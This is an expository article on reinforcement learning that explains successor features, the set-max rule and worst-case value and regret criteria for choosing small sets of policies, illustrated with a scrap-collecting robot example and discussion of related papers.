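# Finding a small set of reinforcement-learning policies for worst-case reward functions

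## Policies, rewards and the value of a set

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Usually the designer writes one reward function, and the agent trains on it to learn one policy, a rule that gives its action, or a probability for each action, in every state. This approach does not suit an agent that must prepare before it knows its reward function, or whose reward function keeps changing. Such an agent can learn a few policies instead of one compromise policy, so that at least one does well whatever the reward function turns out to be.

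In the DeepMind paper *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (ICLR 2021), Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues asked which n policies an agent should learn in advance so that the best of them does as well as possible on the least favourable reward. Stating this problem exactly requires a few definitions, most of which predate the paper.

### Rewards as weighted features

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, dynamics P(s′|s,a) that give the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution D over starting states, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this problem, only the reward varies.

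To let the reward vary in an orderly way, the designer measures d quantities at every step, the features φ, and obtains the reward from them with a vector of weights w:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d

A new task is then a new w. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of an animal that values water and food differently as its thirst and hunger change, and a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

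The successor features (SFs) of a policy π are the discounted feature totals that an agent following π can expect to collect:

ψ = (1 − γ) · E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The factor 1 − γ, which Zahavy and colleagues include and Barreto and colleagues leave out, only changes the scale. It turns the total into a weighted average, so that features between 0 and 1 give a ψ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the same discounted average, taken of the reward. Since w does not change from step to step, it comes out of the sum:

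value = (1 − γ) · E[w·φ₀ + γ w·φ₁ + …] = w·ψ

Nearly everything that follows depends on this simple identity. The vector ψ depends on the dynamics and the policy, and w depends on the task. Once ψ is known, the policy's value under a new reward can be computed with d multiplications and no further experience. As Barreto and colleagues point out, ψ obeys the same recursive equation as an ordinary value function, with the features in place of the reward, so in principle any method for estimating values can also estimate ψ.

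A scrap-collecting robot can serve as the running example. It has a single state, the depot, and three actions: in each step it visits site A, B or C and comes back. A trip to A brings 0.8 kg of glass and 0.2 kg of metal, a trip to B brings 0.2 kg and 0.8 kg, and a trip to C brings 0.6 kg of each. Policy A always visits site A, and likewise for B and C. With γ = 0.9 the discounted glass total of policy A is 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648 + … = 8, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.8. So ψ_A = (0.8, 0.2), ψ_B = (0.2, 0.8) and ψ_C = (0.6, 0.6). The weights state what a kilogram is worth, and a negative weight makes the material a nuisance, as when the depot has to pay for its disposal. The values w·ψ for a few rewards, all with weight vectors of length 1 up to rounding, are:

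| Weights w (glass, metal) | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.85 |

No policy wins every row, which is the reason for keeping more than one.

### The polytope of achievable successor features

The robot can also randomise. If it tosses a fair coin at the start and follows A or B from then on, its expected features are (0.5, 0.5), halfway between ψ_A and ψ_B. More generally, because expectation is linear, the features of a randomised policy are a weighted average of those of its deterministic components (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021, *Successor Feature Sets*). The set K of all achievable ψ is therefore convex. For the robot, K is the triangle with corners ψ_A, ψ_B and ψ_C. In any problem with finitely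 many states and actions, K is a convex polytope, which generalises a convex polygon to any number of dimensions.

The reason becomes clear from a count of how the agent spends its time. Let μ(s,a) be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. These shares are non-negative and sum to 1, and they have to balance, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there:

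Σₐ μ(s′,a) = (1 − γ)D(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a)

These are finitely many linear conditions on a bounded set of numbers, so their solutions form a polytope. Every point in the polytope also corresponds to some policy. For example, if the agent is to spend 30% of its time in a state and 10% of its total time taking action "left" there, it goes left in that state with probability one third. The vector ψ is the sum of μ(s,a)φ(s,a) over all states and actions, where φ(s,a) is averaged over the next state. This makes ψ a linear function of μ, so the possible values of ψ also form a polytope. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves the result this way for discounted problems, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) does the same for long-run averages.

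Deterministic policies lie at the corners of the polytope of time shares. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short argument that every corner has one. Each corner is the unique best point for some reward, and every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy for every reward, so a deterministic policy must lie at that corner. Corners can disappear when time shares are mapped to features. Luo and Pappas show that every corner of the image comes from a deterministic policy, but that a deterministic policy may not map to a corner. For example, a fourth site yielding 0.55 kg of each material would give the robot a fourth deterministic policy, and its ψ would lie inside the triangle.

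The number of deterministic policies, |A| raised to the power |S|, is therefore an upper limit on the number of corners of K, although Zahavy and colleagues give it as the number itself. K can have far fewer corners. Brantley and colleagues plot the achievable set for one state of a 3×3 gridworld with two features and find five corners, each optimal for some reward, while even two actions per cell would allow 512 deterministic policies. Nobody can build K by listing policies, because even a grid of 100 cells with four actions has about 10⁶⁰ of them. A designer can instead choose a w and train a policy on it. For a w of length 1, w·ψ measures how far ψ lies in the direction of w, so perfect training finds a point of K that lies farthest in that direction. At least one of these farthest points is always a corner.

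Choosing between two policies with a single coin toss at the start gives a point on the straight line between their vectors, but averaging their action probabilities in each state generally does not, as Li and colleagues prove for policies that differ in more than one state. Averaging also changes which states the agent reaches. With continuous states or actions, as in robot locomotion, K is still convex, but its boundary may curve.

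### A set of policies and the set-max rule

Suppose the agent has n policies with successor features ψ¹, …, ψⁿ and is given a reward w. The set-max policy (SMP) computes w·ψⁱ for each policy and runs the one with the highest value. The agent chooses once, before its first step, using values averaged over the starting states, and does not switch afterwards. The value of the set under w is therefore the largest w·ψⁱ. If the robot's set contains A and B, it runs A for w = (1, 0) and earns 0.80. For w = (0.71, 0.71), it earns 0.71 with either policy, although C would have earned 0.85.

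The set-max policy is a deliberately cautious way to use a set. Zahavy and colleagues consider every rule that does at least as well as each member of the set on every reward. The set-max policy is the weakest of these rules because it exactly matches the best member, so any value guaranteed for it is also guaranteed for the others. Generalised policy improvement (GPI), which makes a new choice in each state, also belongs to this class. Drawing a member at random does not qualify, because mixing the best member with a worse one lowers the value.

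Such a set has several uses. In transfer, an agent that meets a new task starts from the best policy it already has instead of from scratch. In hierarchical control, the members are low-level skills and an upper level selects among them; the set-max rule amounts to an upper level that needs no training. The set can also give people with different aims a choice of policies. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) builds small portfolios of language models for users who weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness differently. For every weighting, the portfolio must contain a model within a stated tolerance of the optimum for that weighting. A provider can then train, inspect and serve a handful of models, or present them as presets to users who cannot name their weights.

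In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), portfolios of at most ten policies were enough, in three environments, to come close to the optimum across a family of welfare functions ranging from the average of people's outcomes to the outcome of the worst-off. This is encouraging for finding small sets, but those functions are not linear rewards, so the limit of ten does not carry over directly.

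### What the problem assumes

This approach assumes fixed dynamics, so the set of policies offers no protection if the robot's road to site A floods. Robust MDPs, an older line of work, guard against uncertain dynamics and typically produce a single policy.

Rewards must also be linear in features that the designer knows beforehand. Barreto and colleagues argue that the linear form by itself excludes no reward, since the reward can itself be one of the features. A designer who does not know the reward could represent any reward by giving every possible transition its own feature, but the 100-cell grid with four actions would then need 40,000 features. In practice, the designer has to choose in advance a few features that span the rewards that will actually occur. Preferences that are not linear in the feature totals are still excluded. Luo and Pappas mention a transmitter whose hardware ages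 faster than in proportion to its use. With such preferences, the best point of the polytope can lie in the middle of a face, where the agent has to randomise, so picking one deterministic policy from a set will miss it.

Finally, using the set requires knowing w. If the agent isn't given w but sees rewards and features, it can estimate w by ordinary regression. People may find it harder to state their own weights. Kim and colleagues describe a user who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness, but who may find that the model trained on weights (0.75, 0.25) does not behave as intended.

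Here the designer knows the region W from which the reward will come, but not which point in W it will be. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner knows more. It has a finite list of rewards from the start and must return a near-optimal policy for each one. In reward-free exploration, the learner gathers data before it knows anything about the rewards.

### Who moves when

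With these pieces the problem of Zahavy and colleagues fits on one line:

max over sets of n policies, min over w in W, max over members i, of w·ψⁱ

Read from left to right, the line gives the order of events. The designer picks the set, then an adversary who knows the set picks the reward, and then the user, who knows both, picks a policy from the set. The adversary is a way to state a worst-case guarantee and need not represent a real opponent. For W, Zahavy and colleagues mostly use all weight vectors of length at most 1. This limit on length does not restrict which policies can be optimal, because the ball contains every direction and multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is optimal.

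Take the robot with the set {A, B}. An adversary who chooses (−1, 0), so that glass is a nuisance, would cost policy A 0.80, but the user answers with B and loses only 0.20. To do real damage the adversary needs a reward that is bad for both members at once. The worst is (−0.71, −0.71), where the user gets −0.71 from either. With A alone in the set the adversary could point the weights straight against ψ_A and bring the value down to −0.82, so the second member has improved the guarantee. Adding C would not improve it further. (The numbers are negative because the robot has no option to stop collecting.)

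If the designer had to commit to a single policy before the adversary chose a reward, the best choice would be the policy whose ψ has the smallest length, as Zahavy and colleagues note. For the robot, that policy is the fair coin toss between A and B, with ψ = (0.5, 0.5). Its worst-case value is −0.71, exactly the same as the set's, so at the worst reward the user gains nothing over this random policy by choosing after the adversary. Choosing last does help under other rewards, but the worst-case value does not reflect this. Under (1, 0), for example, the coin toss earns 0.50 and the user of the set earns 0.80.

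## Choosing what worst case means

In the scrap-collecting robot's depot example, the designer had no reason to prefer the set {A, B} to a coin toss between A and B when comparing them by worst-case value, but does when comparing them by worst-case regret. Worst-case regret is the largest gap in value, over all allowed rewards, between the optimal policy and the best policy in the set. Changing the criterion can reverse which set is preferred for the same robot, and so can changing the region W from which the reward comes.

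A second depot shows this better than the first, and its numbers replace the earlier ones from here on. The robot again has one state and three sites. A trip to A brings back 0.9 kg of glass and 0.1 kg of metal, a trip to B 0.1 kg of glass and 0.8 kg of metal, and a trip to C 0.3 kg of each. The successor features are therefore ψ_A = (0.9, 0.1), ψ_B = (0.1, 0.8) and ψ_C = (0.3, 0.3), and K is the triangle with these corners. Policy A is optimal when glass is valuable, B when metal is valuable, and C when both are unwanted and the robot should bring back as little as possible.

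### Worst-case value and the shortest vector

Let W again be the unit ball, all weight vectors of length at most 1. Let H be the convex hull of the set's ψ vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The worst-case value of the set is then the negative of the distance from the origin to H.

To see why, fix a reward w. Since w·y is linear in y, its maximum over H lies at one of the ψ vectors, so allowing mixtures of members changes nothing:

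min over w, max over members i, of w·ψⁱ = min over w, max over y in H, of w·y

The ball and H are both convex, closed and bounded, and w·y is linear in each of its arguments. Under these conditions the minimax theorem allows the two players to swap turns without changing the result:

= max over y in H, min over w, of w·y

Now y is chosen before the reward. The worst reward for a given y has length 1 and points in the opposite direction, which gives a value of −‖y‖. The best y is therefore the point of H closest to the origin, and the worst-case value is minus its length.

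Since H lies inside K, no point of H is closer to the origin than the shortest vector in K. That vector belongs to some policy, possibly randomised, whose worst-case value is minus the vector's length. So a single policy matches the best set of any size.

At the second depot the shortest vector in K is ψ_C, with length √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424. C alone attains −0.424, and adding A, B or both does not change this value. The pair {A, B} reaches only −0.668. A designer who follows this criterion would therefore prepare only C. If the user then learns that glass is worth 1 and metal nothing, they would earn 0.3 when 0.9 was available.

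This extends Zahavy and colleagues' observation about a single policy to sets of policies. It follows from the definitions, but they do not state it as a theorem. Their appendix contains one of the steps, replacing a maximum over corners with a maximum over the hull in the proof of an upper limit of −1/√d for features that sum to 1.

In the same appendix, Zahavy and colleagues compare their procedure with apprenticeship learning, in which an agent imitates an expert whose reward it does not know. Without an expert, apprenticeship learning looks for the policy with the shortest ψ. The derivation shows that the best value either method can reach is the same. Zahavy and colleagues grant that both methods serve the same goal but see "no direct connection" between the policies they discover, because each method trains on different rewards. This remark concerns the policies trained along the way,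 so it does not contradict the derivation. The solutions are also related. Zahavy and colleagues say that apprenticeship learning returns the corners of the face of K closest to the expert's features. Without an expert, this is the face closest to the origin. It contains the shortest vector, so its corners form a set with the best possible worst-case value.

Under this criterion, a set of policies can still replace randomisation. At the first depot, the shortest vector lies halfway between ψ_A and ψ_B, so a designer who rules out randomised policies needs both policies. At the second depot, the shortest vector lies at a corner, so a set isn't needed even for that purpose.

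The origin's position strongly affects these results, and it can depend simply on how the depot keeps its records. Suppose the depot records each trip as a surplus or shortfall against a quota of 0.5 kg of glass and 0.4 kg of metal. For any given w, this subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, so the policies rank the same as before under every reward. But their distances from the origin change. C alone now has a worst-case value of −0.224 and {A, B} has −0.038, which reverses the order of the two sets. All three policies together reach 0. Now suppose the depot keeps its original records, but the robot may stay there and collect nothing. That policy has ψ = (0, 0) and a worst-case value of 0, which no set can beat, so the designer would prepare a robot that does nothing.

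### Worst-case regret as a distance

A low value can mean that the policy is poor or that the situation is hard for every policy. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prefer regret for this reason in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. For example, policy C has its lowest value, −0.424, at w = (−0.71, −0.71), but A would earn −0.71 there and B −0.64, so C is optimal and has no regret. C's regret is largest near w = (0.95, −0.32), where glass is valuable and metal is a mild nuisance. C earns 0.19 there, while A would earn 0.82.

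For a set, the definition is:

worst-case regret = max over w in W of [max over x in K of w·x − max over members i of w·ψⁱ]

With the unit ball as W, this too becomes a distance. Replace the best member by the best point y of H, as before, and fix the point x that serves as the benchmark. The adversary then wants a reward that makes w·(x − y) large even for the best y. The minimax theorem applies again, and the result is the distance from x to H. The adversary also chooses x, so

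worst-case regret = max over x in K of the distance from x to H

The distance to a convex region is a convex function, so its maximum over K lies at a corner and only the corners need checking. For the second depot this gives:

| Prepared | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.906 | 1.063 |
| B | −0.806 | 1.063 |
| C | −0.424 | 0.632 |
| Coin toss between A and B | −0.673 | 0.532 |
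| A and B | −0.668 | 0.245 |
| A and C | −0.424 | 0.539 |
| B and C | −0.424 | 0.632 |
| A, B and C | −0.424 | 0 |

Among the pairs, {A, B} has the lowest worst-case value but also the lowest regret. The two criteria also disagree about single policies. The best one under worst-case value always goes to C, while the best one under regret tosses a coin between A and B. The coin toss minimizes regret because its ψ, (0.5, 0.45), is the centre of the smallest circle that encloses the triangle. This circle has radius 0.532.

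A set does better than one policy under regret because the point y can depend on the adversary's benchmark x. With a single policy, the designer has to choose y before the adversary chooses x, and the regret is the distance from y to the farthest corner. With the set {A, B}, the nearest y is A itself if the benchmark is A, and B if it is B. Only C remains uncovered, at a distance of 0.245 from the line between A and B. (The point y is used only in the calculation; the user still runs one member, not a mixture.) Each new member enlarges H or leaves it unchanged, so regret never rises, and it reaches 0 when the set contains a policy for every corner of K.

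Choosing policies by their individual regrets does not work because, as Engelen and colleagues point out, those regrets do not determine the regret of the set. At the depot, A and B each have higher regret than C when prepared alone, but together they form the best pair. Preparing both B and C brings no improvement over C alone.

If members may randomise, a pair can do better than {A, B}. For example, one member can follow A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3, while the other follows B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. The hull then lies closer to C and a little farther from A and B, and the worst-case regret falls from 0.245 to 0.19. So when a set is too small to include every corner, the corners are not always its best members.

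Engelen and colleagues give an example in which regret falls quickly as the set grows. An actuator slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1, and the designer may prepare calibrations c at multiples of 1/8. A calibration succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². With c = 1/2 alone, the worst-case regret is 1/4. With 0, 1/2 and 1 it is 1/16, and with 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 it is 1/64. Each larger set halves the worst-case error, which divides the regret by four because the loss is the square of the error. The unknown here is part of the dynamics, so the example shows how regret behaves in general but can't be used to predict how quickly it falls for uncertain rewards, where the loss is a distance rather than a squared distance.

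Regret is also awkward because its ranking of policies depends on options nobody prepares. Suppose the designer may prepare only one deterministic policy, and a fourth site, D, opens with 1.6 kg of glass and 0.1 kg of metal per trip. The regret of C rises to 1.315, because D is now the benchmark when glass is valuable, while the regret of A stays at 1.063. A therefore replaces C as the best choice, although D itself, with a regret of 1.655, is not worth preparing. The worst-case values of A, B and C do not depend on D. A designer who needs a guaranteed floor, such as a limit on disposal costs, has good reason to accept the conservatism of worst-case value. Regret is the better measure for a set meant to let the user choose once the reward is known, because it accounts for the benefit of that choice.

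### Which rewards to allow

Both criteria also depend on W. The unit ball includes rewards that penalize every feature, and a designer who knows that such rewards will not occur can leave them out. The table compares four regions for W at the second depot. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the weight vectors differ in size between rows.

| Allowed weights | Value: C | Value: A and B | Regret: C | Regret: best single policy | Regret: A and B |
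|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | −0.424 | −0.668 | 0.632 | 0.532 | 0.245 |
| Each between −1 and 1 | −0.600 | −0.900 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.325 |
| Non-negative, summing to 1 | 0.300 | 0.473 | 0.600 | 0.373 | 0 |
| Zero mean, length at most 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.530 | 0 |

The second row is the box. With non-negative features, the worst reward in the box under worst-case value is −1 for every feature, whatever policies the set contains. Zahavy and colleagues mention this as a reason for using the ball, where the adversary has to divide a limited length among the features, so the worst reward changes with the set. In the box, a designer who trained each new policy against the worst reward would train on the same reward every time, obtain C, and stop. Regret avoids this problem. The reward with the largest regret for {A, B} in the box is (−0.875, −1), which depends on both policies.

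Non-negative weights suit features that are always desirable. The weights need a fixed sum, because otherwise they could all be zero, which would make every policy's value zero. With these weights, policy C is useless, because it always earns 0.3, while the better of A and B always earns at least 0.473. A single randomised policy still matches the best set's worst-case value. If the robot follows A with probability 7/15 and B with probability 8/15, it collects 0.473 kg of each material on average. The minimax argument works for any convex, closed and bounded W, not only the ball.

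However, this holds only if W has no gaps. Suppose the designer knows that the reward will be either (1, 0) or (0, 1) and nothing in between. The set {A, B} then has a worst-case value of 0.8, while the best single policy still has 0.473, because the same policy is used for both rewards. A set can therefore improve the worst-case value too when the list of possible rewards is finite.

Requiring the weights to have zero mean leaves only the trade-offs between features. Zahavy and colleagues repeated their grid-world experiment with this restriction and argue that it does not change the problem qualitatively. This is true in their grid world, where exactly one feature equals 1 at each step, so every ψ sums to 1. Subtracting the mean from the weights therefore shifts every policy's value by the same amount and does not change the policies' ranking. At the depot, however, the ψ vectors sum to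 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and the restriction removes every reward under which the robot should simply collect less. Policy C is then unnecessary, and {A, B} has no regret.

They also report that the restriction produced more diverse policies and increased the number of worst-case rewards that affected the optimal value. They cite convergence after two iterations instead of three as evidence for the increase, but if anything this suggests that fewer rewards mattered. Their plots are better evidence for the diversity claim, because they show the policies' features more concentrated on particular items.

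### Minimax regret when the reward is uncertain

Before the work on sets of policies, researchers applied regret to uncertain rewards mostly to find one good policy. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) describes the usual model, an MDP with known dynamics and a convex polytope of possible reward functions instead of a single one. The minimax-regret policy, which may be randomised, has the smallest maximum regret over the polytope.

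Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compare this criterion with maximin, which judges a single policy by its worst-case value. They call maximin conservative, and their test problems show why. Each state and action has its own lower and upper limit on the reward, so the possible rewards form a box. Since an agent cannot spend a negative share of its time anywhere, every policy does worst when all rewards are at their lower limits. The maximin policy is therefore the optimal policy for those lowest rewards, and the upper limits don't affect it.

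Their method for computing minimax regret alternates between two problems. The first is to find the policy with the smallest regret against a short list of adversaries, each consisting of a reward and the policy that is optimal for it. The second is to find the adversary against which this policy has the largest regret. If that regret is no larger than the value found in the first problem, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the method adds the new adversary to the list and repeats both steps.

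The first problem is an ordinary linear program, but the second takes more computation. The adversary chooses both a reward and a benchmark policy, and the value it maximises contains their product, so a search can stop at a local maximum. Regan and Boutilier turn the problem into a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which limits the exact method to small MDPs. In their tests, a relaxation that drops the yes-or-no requirement kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%. Maximin, in contrast, requires only two linear programs.

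Regan and Boutilier tested both criteria in a setting where the agent can ask the user about the reward. Each question asks whether the reward for one state and action is at least a certain number, and the answer halves the interval of possible values for that reward. On 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, the regret method chose questions about states and actions that its policy or the adversary's policy visited often. On average, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions about the 50 unknown rewards. The intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end, so most of the agent's uncertainty about the reward had no effect on the choice of policy.

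In a larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, the regret method's questions covered 12% of the states and actions, compared with 68% for the corresponding maximin method. The regret policies also lost much less under the true reward in both problems. Part of that advantage may come from better questions rather than from the criterion for choosing a policy. On the random MDPs, the regret method even achieved a higher worst-case value than the maximin methods after the first few questions, because the answers to its questions had ruled out more of the rewards that mattered.

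Computing a minimax-regret policy is hard in general. As Oh and Kim report, Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Xu and Mannor also gave a linear program for cases in which the designer can list the nondominated policies, those that are strictly better than all others for at least one allowed reward. Let gⁱ be the successor features of the i-th such policy. The program chooses probabilities cᵢ, which sum to 1, and the smallest δ for which

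w·gʲ − Σᵢ cᵢ w·gⁱ ≤ δ for every nondominated policy j and every allowed w

The left side is the regret of the mixture when policy j is the benchmark. At the second depot, with the box as W, one solution gives A and B probability ½ each and C probability 0, with δ = 0.75. The program builds its mixture from a set of policies, but the user receives only the mixture. If the user received the whole set and could choose from it after learning w, the regret would be 0.

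The list of nondominated policies can be very long. The space of rewards divides into regions with one optimal policy each, and Oh and Kim build the list by crossing from each region into its neighbours. The running time grows linearly with the length of the list. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier found that a small part of the list can give a very close approximation to minimax regret. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2011), they report that the full list is generally so long that it undermines the speed-up it was meant to provide, and they add and remove policies while the agent is asking the user questions. These findings are encouraging for small sets, but they concern computing one mixed policy and do not establish how much regret a small set leaves when the user may choose from it.

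Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. They prepare k policies for a finite list of possible MDPs, which may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, and assume that the user learns the true MDP before choosing a policy. In one example, a rescue team trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and sees the actual layout on arrival. Each extra plan requires training and approval, so the team can prepare only a few.

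Their algorithm divides the MDPs into k groups and finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret for each group. This approach doesn't exclude the best set of k policies, because any k policies divide the MDPs into groups according to which policy does best. To avoid checking every division and every policy, the algorithm discards sets of candidates once it can prove that none of them improves on the best solution so far. Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1 by translating each logical formula into a list of MDPs for which a policy without regret exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

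In all of Lutz and colleagues' benchmarks, regret fell most when a second policy was added, often to nearly zero. The depot follows the same pattern if all policies are deterministic. The best single policy has a regret of 0.632, the best pair lowers this by 0.387 to 0.245, and the full set of three lowers it to 0. Part of the first drop is due to the ban on randomising, since the coin toss already lowers a single policy's regret to 0.532. Lutz and colleagues impose this ban mainly for computational reasons and consider it mild, because deterministic sets often had no regret on their benchmarks. That supports the ban for their larger sets, but it does not show how much better a single randomised policy would have done.

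When the dynamics are uncertain, it is hard even to check whether a given set of policies keeps its regret below a limit. Engelen and colleagues prove that this check is as hard as deciding whether a formula built from polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers, even for deterministic policies in problems without cycles. When the dynamics are fixed and the rewards are linear, the check reduces to computing distances from the corners of K, which is easy for a triangle but takes a lot of work when K has many corners.

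Two other criteria relax the comparison with the optimum. A ratio criterion requires the best member to earn at least a fixed fraction of the optimal value under every allowed reward, which makes sense only if those values are positive. A probabilistic coverage criterion assumes a distribution over rewards and requires the set to come within a stated tolerance of the optimum except on a small share of that distribution. Delage and Mannor apply a related idea to single policies in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. Their percentile criterion ranks a policy by the performance it exceeds with a chosen probability. Regan and Boutilier consider it somewhat less pessimistic than maximin but object that it gives no bound on performance, since the loss can be any size under the rewards in the excluded share.

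## Adding policies one at a time against the worst reward

Comparing every possible set of policies to find the one with the best worst-case value is impractical except in tiny problems, so Zahavy and colleagues build the set one policy at a time. They look for the reward on which the current set does worst, train a policy for that reward, add it to the set and repeat.

### The procedure

The region W is again the unit ball. The procedure has four steps:

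1. Draw a random weight vector, train a policy on it and estimate the policy's ψ. This policy is the first member of the set.
2. Find w̄, the reward in W under which the best member of the set earns least. What it earns there is the set's worst-case value.
3. Train a new policy on w̄ with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, and estimate its ψ. This policy is the best response to w̄.
4. If the new policy earns more under w̄ than the worst-case value from step 2, add it to the set and go back to step 2. Otherwise discard it and stop.

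Step 2 needs only the ψ vectors and no experience in the environment. It amounts to a small convex problem:

minimise v over w and v, subject to w·ψⁱ ≤ v for every member i, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The problem has d + 1 unknowns, with one condition for each member and one for the length of w. Because it is convex, a standard solver finds the global minimum. Zahavy and colleagues used CVXPY, a Python package for such problems. They also show how to split the problem into n smaller ones, one for each member. Solving each one gives the worst reward for which that member is the best, and the lowest of the n values is the answer. Either method takes little computation compared with training a policy.

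At the depot, suppose that the first random reward is (0.8, 0.6). Policy A earns 0.78 under it, B 0.56 and C 0.42, so training returns A. The procedure then runs as follows:

| Set | Worst reward w̄ | Worst-case value | Best response | Its value under w̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.99, −0.11) | −0.906 | B | −0.188 |
| A and B | (−0.66, −0.75) | −0.668 | C | −0.423 |
| A, B and C | (−0.71, −0.71) | −0.424 | C | −0.424 |

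With A alone in the set, the worst reward points in the direction opposite to ψ_A and penalises glass heavily. B brings back the least glass, so it is the best response. Once the set contains A and B, the worst reward has to penalise both materials, and C becomes the best response. C is also optimal for the next worst reward, so the last training run finds C again. This brings no gain, so the procedure stops with all three policies. Under the final worst reward, A earns −0.707 and B −0.636, so C is the only active policy.

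In every round, the last column also gives an upper bound on the worst-case value of any set of policies. A set's worst-case value cannot exceed what it earns under w̄, and no set can earn more under w̄ than the optimal policy does. Once the set contains A and B, the designer knows that the best attainable worst-case value lies between −0.668 and −0.423, and can judge whether training more policies is worthwhile.

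The result depends on the first reward. Choosing its direction at random gives A as the first policy about 44% of the time, B 42% and C 14%. Starting from B, the procedure adds A and then C. Starting from C, it stops at once, because C is already optimal for its own worst reward. The designer ends up with either all three policies or C alone. The two results are equally good by the procedure's criterion, although only the full set has no regret.

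### Strict improvement and the stopping guarantee

Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case value strictly increases in every round until the procedure stops. It cannot fall, because a new policy only gives the user another option, but proving that it cannot stay the same is harder.

Suppose that adding the new policy did not raise the worst-case value. Under the worst reward for the enlarged set, the old policies would then earn no more than the old worst-case value, so this reward would also be a worst reward for the old set. But the old set has only one worst reward, w̄, and the new policy earns more than the old worst-case value under w̄, which contradicts the assumption.

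The worst reward for the old set points opposite to the point of the hull H closest to the origin. A convex region has only one closest point, so the old set has only one worst reward. The value rises because the best response lies on the origin's side of the line (or plane) through that closest point at right angles to w̄, so adding it brings H closer to the origin. At the depot, C is on the origin's side of the line through A and B.

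If training is perfect and always returns a deterministic policy at a corner of K, each round adds a new corner to the set. A finite problem has finitely many corners, so the procedure must end.

Zahavy and colleagues guarantee that when the algorithm ends, no single additional policy would raise the worst-case value. The ceiling implies the stronger claim that no other set of any size can do better, because the best response, which is optimal among all policies, then earns exactly the worst-case value under w̄. They write that in general nothing can be said about the final value, but duality shows that it equals minus the length of the shortest vector in K. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) derives this result and calls it problematic, because the goal was to build a diverse set.

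The original paper gives a limit for one class of problems. Suppose that the entries of every ψ are non-negative and sum to 1, so ψ lies in the simplex. This happens when exactly one feature equals 1 at each step, for example when each feature marks a group of states. An adversary can then set every weight to −1/√d. This weight vector has length 1, and every policy earns −1/√d under it, so no set can have a higher worst-case value. The limit is −0.447 with five features and −0.316 with ten. A set reaches it if some mixture of its members spends an equal share of time on each feature, as when d policies each spend all their time on a different one. The limit for two features is −0.707, but C exceeds it at the depot because the ψ vectors there have different sums, so the limit does not apply.

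Another theorem shows that the designer need not keep inactive policies in memory. Discarding them all in each round does not lower the worst-case value, and the next best response will still bring a strict improvement. The proof uses the convex problem in step 2. An inactive policy earns less than v under w̄, so its condition has slack, and removing a condition with slack from a convex problem does not change the minimum. The guarantee covers only the worst-case value. At the depot, it would allow the designer to delete A and B at the end, which would raise the worst-case regret from 0 to 0.632.

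### When the origin enters the hull

Zahavy and colleagues assume features between 0 and 1, and their proof of strict improvement uses the lower bound of 0, although they remark that their analysis only needs bounded features. The proof requires the worst reward's weight vector to have the maximum length of 1. When features are non-negative, a weight of −1/√d on every feature gives every policy with a non-zero ψ a negative value, so the worst-case value is negative. Scaling a shorter worst-case vector up to length 1 would make that value even lower, so no shorter vector can be the worst reward.

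The proof excludes the case in which all the ψ vectors are zero, but it also fails if only one vector in the set is zero. Suppose the set contains A and the policy of staying at the depot, which has ψ = (0, 0). The worst-case value is then 0, and every reward under which A earns 0 or less is a worst reward. If the solver returns (−0.7, −0.7), no policy earns more than 0 and the procedure stops. If it returns (−0.5, 0.5), B earns 0.35 and the procedure adds it to the set, although the worst-case value stays at 0. Whether the robot learns to collect metal therefore depends on the solver's arbitrary choice among the worst rewards.

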